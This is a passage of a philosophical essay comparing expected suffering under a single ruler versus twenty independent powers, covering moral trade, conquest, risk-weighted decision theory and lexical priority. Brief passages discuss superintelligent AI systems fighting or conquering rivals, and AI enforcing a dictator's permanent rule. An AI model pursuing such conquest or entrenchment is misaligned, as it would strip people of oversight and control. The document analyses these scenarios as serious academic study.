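Ord sees lack of trust as the main practical obstacle to moral trade. Each side has to know the other is keeping its promise, which is hard when the promise is about what someone does out of sight for years. He suggests inspections, repeated deals that either side can end, and having a third party hold money that either side would forfeit by cheating.

Cheating is especially dangerous here because the payment makes the cruel power richer. In the 0.8 case, a power that broke the deal could spend 6.25 units on cruelty instead of its original 5, so paying it lowers expected suffering only if the chance of cheating is below 80 percent. Others need to trust a power more if it demands a larger payment. If other uses are worth only 0.2 times as much to it as cruelty, a payment of 20 units leaves it with 25, and the chance of cheating has to be below 20 percent.

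Althaus and colleagues suspect that a fanatic's promises are less believable than threats, because people know that the fanatic thinks they are evil. Hitler, for example, betrayed his pact with Stalin. Paying a fanatic in instalments would limit the loss from such a betrayal.

The other problem Ord raises is whether the seller would have stopped anyway. A power might exaggerate its cruelty, or take up cruelty it doesn't much care for, to collect the payment. If three of the 19 others successfully pretended to be cruel, the remaining 16 would have to pay four powers a total of 5 units, or 0.31 each. Ord notes that contract law can't solve this problem, since no court can establish what somebody would otherwise have done.

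Distance makes it harder for other powers to restrain a cruel one. Tomasik calculates that delegates from the edge of the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, would need 55 million years to reach a meeting at its centre, even travelling as radio signals. There would be time for about 10,000 rounds of negotiation before the expansion of the universe carried the galaxies too far apart, but the rulers of a distant galaxy could destroy any inspectors sent to check on them. He suggests making the main bargains before anyone leaves Earth, or settling each galaxy with a mixture of factions that can watch each other, which would be closer to sharing power than to dividing it.

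#### When nobody's wants fill up

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill see great potential in moral trade. They compare it to collecting every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait. A collector can get most of them with a small part of the world's wealth because few other owners care as much. Similarly, people who only want the Milky Way could leave distant galaxies to others, as the easygoers do in Forethought's auction model, with little loss to either side. Superintelligent AI might also make negotiation nearly effortless and contracts unbreakable, which would remove much of the trust problem.

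They are much less hopeful about trade between parties whose wants are never satisfied and who don't care when or where they use their resources. Two such parties would each want every galaxy for a specific use. Unless one use happens to satisfy both, neither can gain much by trading. Similar values don't necessarily help. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist.

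This argument mostly concerns parties that find each other's projects worthless rather than terrible. Other powers may want cruelty to stop, so a trade is possible even if everybody's wants are limitless. But in that case, they would have liked to use every unit of resources they give up. With v at 0.8, stopping one unit of suffering takes 0.25 units of resources, and they will make the trade if preventing that suffering is worth at least that much to them. With v at 0.2, it takes 4 units. Powers that care more about their own projects than about strangers may accept the first trade but not the second, and becoming richer won't change their minds, because they can always use more resources for their own projects.

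So payment is most likely to work on rulers whose taste for cruelty is mild or easily sated. But when each ruler holds a vast share of resources, these milder rulers account for only a small part of the expected suffering, as the earlier mix of sated and insatiable rulers showed. Even if deals with them were common, s could therefore stay low.

### The case for fewer powers

Some people who work on s-risks think the risk of conflict between powers outweighs any benefit of dividing resources among them. The Effective Altruism Foundation, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk, made conflict between advanced AI systems its research priority. In the discussion under *Effective Altruism Foundation plans for 2020*, it said it hoped to reduce s-risks partly by making the future less multipolar, and also through research on peaceful bargaining.

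Althaus and colleagues warn that wars between superintelligences could cause suffering on a scale never seen before, and that wars in space could last an extraordinarily long time.

Threats are the other part, and the Foundation's plans describe them as possibly among the largest sources of expected suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of someone who doesn't care about animals but threatens to mistreat many of them to extort resources from someone who does. Strong defence doesn't protect against this, because a power can carry out such a threat entirely within its own borders.

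Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, take the opposite side in a draft paper about AI. They suppose that each new superintelligent system has a 10 percent chance of sharing humanity's values. Humanity would then have a 10 percent chance of a friendly ruler if one system defeated all the others, whereas if many survived, about 10 percent of them would be friendly, and people might also protect themselves by joining coalitions, as small states do. They prefer that many systems survive unless the systems are likely to fight persistently, in which case people could become civilian casualties.

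Their argument is about human survival, and a few powerful actors friendly to humanity may be enough to ensure that. It supports division less strongly when the concern is cruelty, because nine decent powers can stop a cruel tenth only if they are willing to act against it.

The disagreement is hard to settle because nobody knows how often rivals would fail to reach a deal that both preferred to fighting. In the running example, even if other powers prevent 40 percent of the cruelty, division helps only if X is below 2. A cruel ruler of everything would create 100 units of suffering, so a 1-in-50 chance of a conflict that bad would cancel the whole advantage.

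### Conquest

Division may not last. If one power conquers the rest, s drops to zero because no other power is left to intervene, and the world has the single ruler that division was supposed to avoid.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model when this would happen with AI systems. The leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than the runner-up's lag plus the time the runner-up needs to prepare a defence. If the runner-up is about 60 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence, a leader that needs 6 days to prepare an attack is almost certain to win. If the lag is 15 days and the attack takes 30 days to prepare, the leader's chance is about 0.3 percent. A leader with a long lead can therefore defeat a rival that could have defended itself given more time.

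According to *How to make the future better*, a country or company with a temporary lead in technology could come to dominate everyone else without fighting, by claiming unowned resources elsewhere in the solar system. These might give it a billion times as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun, enough to outgrow all the others.

Some rulers would also gamble on conquest where others would compromise. If two equally strong sides fight for everything, each has a 50 percent chance of getting what it wants. In Tomasik's example of the ecologists and the animal welfarists, a compromise gives each side about 60 percent of what it wants for certain, because each can concede what matters least to it. But compromise fails with a ruler whose satisfaction grows faster than their resources. If satisfaction grows with the square of resources, a power with 5 units gets 25 from keeping them and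 10,000 from ruling all 100. It would risk everything for any chance of victory above 1 in 400. Tomasik thinks such agents are rare, but one among the 20 powers would be enough to start a war.

Suppose one of 20 powers might eventually conquer the rest, and most of the suffering would come afterwards. Without a conquest, expected harm is 3 if other powers prevent 40 percent of the cruelty. After a conquest, expected harm is 5, leaving out the harm of the war itself, because the conqueror has a 5 percent chance of being cruel if every power is equally likely to win. Division still lowers expected harm, but by less than it would if conquest were impossible.

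If cruel powers are five times as likely to win, the conqueror is cruel about 18 percent of the time, and expected harm after a conquest is about 18. Overall expected harm is then 3(1 − c) + 18c, where c is the chance of conquest. Once c is above roughly 13 percent, this is more than 5, the expected harm under a single ruler with a 5 percent chance of being cruel, perhaps one chosen by a fair process. If the alternative was instead a ruler who had won the same kind of war sooner, division would at worst have delayed the outcome.

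Delaying conquest may make little difference over very long periods. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of conquest each year, resources would stay divided for about 1,000 years on average. In a future of a million years, about 99.9 percent of the time would come after the conquest, and expected suffering would depend almost entirely on who won.

Strong defence could prevent this. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* suggests that if star systems are much easier to defend than to attack, their first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely, apart from any they sold or gave away. Strong defence would protect cruel owners, as Baumann fears, but it would also stop them from taking anyone else's share. Suppose cruel powers are five times as likely to win a war of conquest. If strong defence cut both the chance of conquest (from 30 percent) and s (from 0.4) to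 zero, expected harm would fall from about 7.6 to 5.

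## Whether the spread of outcomes matters when the average is equal

One ruler and 20 independent powers can produce the same expected suffering but very different ranges of outcomes. In the running example, the average is 5 units either way, but a single ruler creates 100 units or none, while 20 independent powers usually create 0, 5 or 10. Someone who counts every unit equally and is neutral about risk will be indifferent between these worlds, but other people may prefer one of them.

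The singleton's outcomes are as spread out as possible for a range of 0 to 100 units and an average of 5, because both lie at the extremes. The singleton is therefore worse if each extra unit of suffering is worse than the last, and the divided world is worse if each extra unit matters less than the last. This is Jensen's inequality again, but the curve now describes how bad a given amount of suffering is, not how much of it a ruler creates.

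### Curved scales and cut-offs

Suppose badness grows with the square of suffering, so that 100 units are 400 times as bad as 5. The singleton's expected badness is then 0.05 × 100² = 500. For the 20 powers, expected badness is the variance of total suffering plus the square of its average, or 23.75 + 25, which is about 49. If badness instead grows with the square root of suffering, expected badness is 0.5 for the singleton and about 1.7 for the 20 powers.

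A simple argument against both curves is that a prisoner's pain doesn't become better or worse because other people are imprisoned far away. If we add up what each victim goes through, the twentieth cruel region is exactly as bad as the first.

Some people care mainly about avoiding a catastrophe, and then the answer depends on what counts as one:

| Suffering that counts as a catastrophe | Chance with one ruler | Chance with 20 powers |
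|---|---|---|
| Any at all | 5% | 64% |
| 10 units or more | 5% | 26% |
| 15 units or more | 5% | 7.5% |
| 20 units or more | 5% | 1.6% |
| 50 units or more | 5% | about 1 in 90 million |

The preference flips at a cut-off somewhere between 15 and 20 units, and it is hard to justify putting the cut-off on one side of that range rather than the other. Using a cut-off also means ignoring differences in suffering between outcomes on the same side of it. Someone who only wanted to avoid reaching 50 units would prefer a world certain to contain 49 to the singleton, although that world's expected suffering is nearly ten times as high.

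In *Beyond Existential Risk*, Forethought makes a similar objection to the rule that we should maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. In its example, a strong world government would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1 percent to zero, but would make the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as it lasted. Under the rule, we should choose the government even though the loss is bigger than the gain.

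### Giving more weight to the worse outcomes

People can also dislike the singleton's gamble while agreeing that 100 units are exactly 20 times as bad as 5. *Precis of Risk and Rationality* (Buchak 2017) summarises a theory that allows this, risk-weighted expected utility. It values a gamble by starting with the worst possible outcome and adding each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight. For an improvement with probability q, the weight is q in ordinary expected utility and r(q) in Buchak's theory, where r is a "risk function" that differs from person to person. A person whose risk function is r(q) = q² is risk-avoidant and counts an improvement with an 80 percent chance at only 64 percent of its size.

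With this risk function, the singleton starts at −100 and has a 95 percent chance of improving by 100, so its value is

−100 + 0.95² × 100 = −9.75.

The same method, applied to each possible number of cruel powers, gives about −7.56 for the divided world. A risk-neutral person would value both worlds at −5. Someone with r(q) = q² values a gamble as if it would be played twice and they would get the worse result.

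Mogensen (2022), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, reports Buchak's suggestion that caring five times as much about the worse half of the outcomes as about the better half is close to the limit of reasonable risk avoidance. Under one risk function that fits this (q raised to the power 2.58), the singleton has a value of about −12.4 and the divided world about −8.5.

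The main reason to take such a theory seriously is that many people make choices that seem sensible but don't fit expected utility theory. In the Allais paradox, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89 percent chance of $1 million, a 10 percent chance of $5 million and a 1 percent chance of nothing. But they prefer a 10 percent chance of $5 million to an 11 percent chance of $1 million. Both cases ask whether to swap an 11 percent chance of $1 million for a 10 percent chance of $5 million, so expected utility theory requires the same answer in each. A risk-avoidant person can answer differently because only the first swap gives up a guarantee. Pettigrew (2020), in *Risk, rationality and expected utility theory*, replies that expected utility theory can be made to fit every preference that Buchak's theory can. This defends expected utility theory but doesn't show that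 anyone ought to be indifferent between the two worlds.

Maximin, the most cautious rule, judges an option only by its worst possible outcome. It rates the divided and undivided worlds equally, because all 20 powers in the divided world might be cruel. The chance of this is about 1 in 10²⁶, but maximin ignores probabilities. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, extends Buchak's theory so that the worst outcome can have infinite weight while the others still count. Options with equally bad worst outcomes can then be ranked by their other outcomes, and the next-worst outcomes favour division.

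#### Risks to people and risks to totals

Buchak thinks we should be very risk-avoidant when our choices mostly affect future people. We don't know how they feel about risk, so she thinks we should choose in a way that none of them could reasonably reject as reckless. For example, an acquaintance might have either a spasm or a pulled muscle. Heat would cure a spasm but cause agony with a pulled muscle. She thinks we should use ice, which is at worst moderately painful in either case.

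Despite this apparent case for dividing the world, each future person faces the same risk whether or not it is divided. Suppose the population is spread evenly over 20 regions. Each person has a 5 percent chance of living under a cruel ruler, whether a singleton rules every region or 20 powers rule one each. If a cruel ruler would treat them equally badly in both cases, even the most cautious person has no reason to prefer either world. The two worlds differ only in whether everyone would suffer together.

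Mogensen gives an example in which individuals face a risk but the total does not. Two people each have a welfare of 5, and a coin flip would leave one with 11 and the other with 0. Total welfare is certain to rise from 10 to 11. But each person has an even chance of losing everything, and with r(q) = q² each would value the flip at only 2.75. He argues that respecting other people's attitudes to risk requires considering each person's prospects first. If he is right, respecting those attitudes is no reason to favor division here, and anyone who prefers the divided world needs a separate reason to be cautious about totals.

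### The case for ignoring risk

In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Michael Zhao defends risk neutrality. He argues that all but the most risk-averse people would want us to choose the option with the highest expected value every time, because luck averages out over a long series of decisions. In *Risk aversion and the long run*, Thoma (2019) makes a related argument against Buchak that someone who thinks about long courses of action will act nearly as an expected utility maximizer would.

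Suppose somebody makes 1,000 independent choices like the one between a singleton and 20 powers, each about a separate 100 units. Expected suffering is 5,000 units whatever they choose. With r(q) = q², choosing the singleton every time scores about −5,390, and choosing the 20 powers every time scores about −5,090. The singleton is 29 percent worse in a single choice, 6 percent worse over 1,000 choices, and about 0.2 percent worse over a million.

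But there may be only one choice of world order, with stakes so large that a person's other decisions can't average out the risk. Wilkinson's *Can risk aversion survive the long run?* argues that risk aversion survives such appeals to averaging. Stefánsson's *Longtermism and social risk-taking* defends a weaker form of the averaging argument, in which planners should judge a risky policy together with the other risks their society will face. Some policies that would be too risky alone then look acceptable. This would support the case for a singleton only if the other risks were of a similar size and didn't all go wrong together.

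According to Mogensen, Pettigrew showed in 2022 that a highly risk-avoidant utilitarian with apparently reasonable estimates should prefer humanity to die out, because human survival might go terribly wrong. Most people would reject this conclusion, and Pettigrew treated it as a reason to doubt that way of setting priorities. Someone who prefers 20 powers to one because they are risk-avoidant should at least check what else their risk function implies.

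Caution about how the world turns out is also easily confused with caution about wasting one's own efforts. Suppose a campaigner can either prevent 1 unit of suffering for certain, or lower the chance of a cruel singleton from 5 to 3.9 percent. The second campaign prevents 1.1 units on average but will almost certainly make no difference. Someone averse to very bad totals should still prefer it, because it makes the worst outcome less likely, though many people would call the first campaign the cautious choice. Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the desire to make a difference* that aversion to the risk of making no difference conflicts with benevolence, which is concern for how the world goes rather than for one's own part in it.

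Risk neutrality has its own problem, because the average may not exist. If the probabilities of extremely good and extremely bad futures fall too slowly as those futures get more extreme, the sum that defines expected value can come to anything, depending on the order in which we add the terms. Wilkinson, in *The unexpected value of the future*, thinks the evidence plausibly supports such a distribution, and that expected value theory alone could then never rank one option above another. He proposes a stronger way of comparing options that may solve the problem. One ruler and 20 rulers should be fairly easy to compare, since their expected suffering is equal for any given amount of resources, even if we have no idea what that amount will be.

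### Giving extreme suffering absolute priority

Some people think that no amount of mild discomfort could be as bad as extreme suffering. On such views, preventing extreme suffering takes precedence over preventing mild suffering (Vinding, 2022, *Lexical priority to extreme suffering*). Philosophers call this lexical priority, after the way words in a dictionary are ordered by their first letter, then by their second.

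A rule for comparing torture with headaches doesn't determine how to compare 5 units of torture with 100, so people with this view need not prefer a singleton, even though it has only a 5 percent chance of containing any extreme suffering. If they add up extreme suffering in the ordinary way, the expected amount is 5 units in both worlds and they should be indifferent. They would have a reason to prefer the singleton if they thought that each extra unit of extreme suffering mattered less than the last. In the most extreme version, only the first unit matters, and going from one cruel region to 20 makes nothing worse, which is very hard to believe. The goal of having no extreme suffering at all would also have to cover only the future, because there has already been a great deal of it.

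Absolute priority could still determine which world is better if the two contained different kinds of suffering. Suppose that only a ruler with at least 50 units could develop the means to cause agony, and that smaller powers could inflict nothing worse than discomfort. The divided world would then be better however much discomfort it contained. If the means required few resources, every cruel power would have them and this difference would disappear.

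*Lexicality between mild discomfort and unbearable suffering* (Vinding, 2022) sets out the usual objection to these views, which is a continuum argument. For any state of suffering, there is a slightly milder one that would be worse if it lasted long enough. Repeating this step eventually leads to mild discomfort, so enough mild discomfort must be able to outweigh agony.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* replies that every step can be true without the conclusion following. Suppose there are three levels of suffering. One case of level two has a badness of 2, and one case of level three has a badness of 4. As cases are added, the total badness of level-one suffering approaches 3 but never reaches it, and the total for level two approaches 6. Enough level-one suffering can then outweigh a case of level two, and enough level-two suffering can outweigh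 a case of level three, but no amount of level-one suffering can outweigh a case of level three. The drawback is that additional victims at the same level eventually add almost nothing to the total, which is the same claim that made the "any at all" view so hard to accept.

### Whether badness has a limit

Total badness might also have a limit. Suppose the badness of s units of suffering is s/(s + 10), which approaches 1 but never reaches it. The singleton's expected badness is then about 0.045 and the divided world's is about 0.27, nearly six times as much, because the limit caps how bad a singleton can be, while the first few units of suffering from the 20 powers already add much of the possible badness.

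Forethought considers a lower limit on how bad an outcome can be very implausible. Its "common-sense infernotopia" is the solar system full of beings in excruciating pain from the earlier thought experiment. There, a hell ten times as large seemed about ten times as bad. Forethought argues that however bad the first hell is, we could always make it twice as bad by making it much bigger. By contrast, making a wonderful society ten times larger doesn't seem to make it anything like ten times better.

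If goodness has a limit that a single happy solar system nearly reaches, and badness has none, then the roughly 10²² star systems within our reach could contain 10²² times more bad than good. Even a tiny chance that somebody would devote them all to suffering would make humanity's survival bad in expectation. Forethought uses this to argue against the view that goodness has a limit.

One ruler and 20 are equally bad in expectation only if badness is proportional to suffering, so that ten times the suffering is ten times as bad. It isn't enough for badness to have no upper limit. The square root of suffering has no limit either, but if badness grew that way, expected badness would be lower with one ruler.

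#### Everything that has already happened

The shape of the curve may matter less than it seems, because the suffering would be added to a world that already contains a lot. A short piece of almost any smooth curve is nearly straight. If the total suffering from history, animals and other civilisations is already large, the part of the curve that our choices can affect may be nearly straight too.

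With the same two curves as before, the effect is:

| Suffering that exists anyway | Square: how many times worse is one ruler? | Limited badness: how many times worse are 20 powers? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.3 | 5.9 |
| 100 | 1.43 | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| 10,000 | 1.005 | 1.009 |

In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2024) prove results of this kind for a wide range of theories, including average utilitarianism, which judges a world by its average welfare. The results require the existing population, counting past animals, to be large compared with the population at stake. By their very conservative estimate, at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the dinosaurs died out, compared with fewer than 10¹⁰ people alive now. That is large enough for a choice about present-day states. But a civilisation spread across space might support 10⁵² lives, and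 the number of Earth's past animals would be negligible by comparison.

There might still be enough suffering elsewhere to make the difference small. The whole universe is at least 150 times larger than the part we could ever reach. If every part of that size had a civilisation like ours, with the same 5 units of expected suffering, there would be about 750 units beyond our reach. The two worlds would then differ by only about 6 percent on the squared scale and 12 percent on the limited one. This estimate depends on alien civilisations, about which we know nothing.

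Many people will think the suffering of ancient animals can't be relevant to how we should arrange the future, and Forethought counts this as an objection to the idea that value has a limit. One response is to apply the curve only to what happens from now on. Tarsney and Thomas reply that this gives up the idea of making the *world* better. This restriction can also lead two people with the same values and information to work against each other because they live at different times.

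A known amount of existing suffering doesn't weaken Buchak's kind of caution. If there are already 1,000 units of suffering, the values of −9.75 and −7.56 become −1,009.75 and −1,007.56, and the gap between them is still 2.19. Her risk function adjusts the probabilities, so the starting amount of suffering doesn't matter.

### Rulers who leave and rulers who stay

A singleton can also spread its risk over time. Suppose 20 rulers govern the whole world one after another, each controls 5 of the 100 units, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of being cruel. The possible totals and their probabilities are the same as for 20 powers side by side. A world government with regular changes of ruler is therefore as well diversified as a divided world, as long as the rulers are independent and don't, for example, choose their own successors.

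This stops being true if some rulers never leave:

| Who stays | Chance of any cruel rule in 20 terms | Expected cruel terms | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64% | 1 | 1.0 |
| The first ruler, cruel or not | 5% | 1 | 4.4 |
| Only cruel rulers | 64% | 7.8 | 7.4 |

If the first ruler stays in power whether cruel or decent, average suffering is the same as under regular succession, but the outcomes are more spread out. Someone who wanted to avoid any cruel rule at all would even prefer a permanent ruler, because having fewer rulers makes it less likely that any of them is cruel.

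The average rises when decent rulers step down and cruel ones don't, because each new ruler is another chance for permanent cruel rule to begin. The probability that it has begun is 64 percent by the twentieth term and over 99 percent by the hundredth. To find the expected number of cruel terms in the first twenty, we add the probability that cruel rule has begun by the first term (5 percent), by the second (9.75 percent) and so on up to the twentieth, which gives 7.8. At 5 units a term, expected suffering rises from 5 units to 39. The asymmetry is realistic, since a ruler who respects term limits is probably less likely to be cruel than one who abolishes them.

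A cruel ruler could make their rule permanent in stages. Forethought describes a dictator who secures power for ten years, uses them to secure 20 more, and in that time gets artificial general intelligence, which makes the regime permanent. AI systems could enforce its rules indefinitely because they can keep exact copies of themselves and check that their goals haven't changed. Suppose a cruel ruler has an even chance of achieving each of three such extensions, the last of them permanent. Only one cruel ruler in eight would stay in power permanently, but the chance that one of the first 20 rulers does so would still be 12 percent, and for the first 100 it would be 47 percent.

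Permanent rulers might become kinder, a hope raised in the essay on secure power. But Forethought points out that a dictator could protect their existing aims by choosing never to hear moral arguments they suspected would change their mind.

None of this favours division unless cruel rulers are more likely to become permanent in a singleton. If each of 20 regions has its own line of rulers, and cruel ones never leave, expected suffering is still 39 units, although the standard deviation falls from about 37 units to 8. But if neighbours always made sure that a cruel ruler left after one term, the divided world's expected suffering would return to 5 units. Caplan's argument that a world tyranny would outlast a national one, because there would be no freer countries to envy, is therefore about the average as well as the spread.
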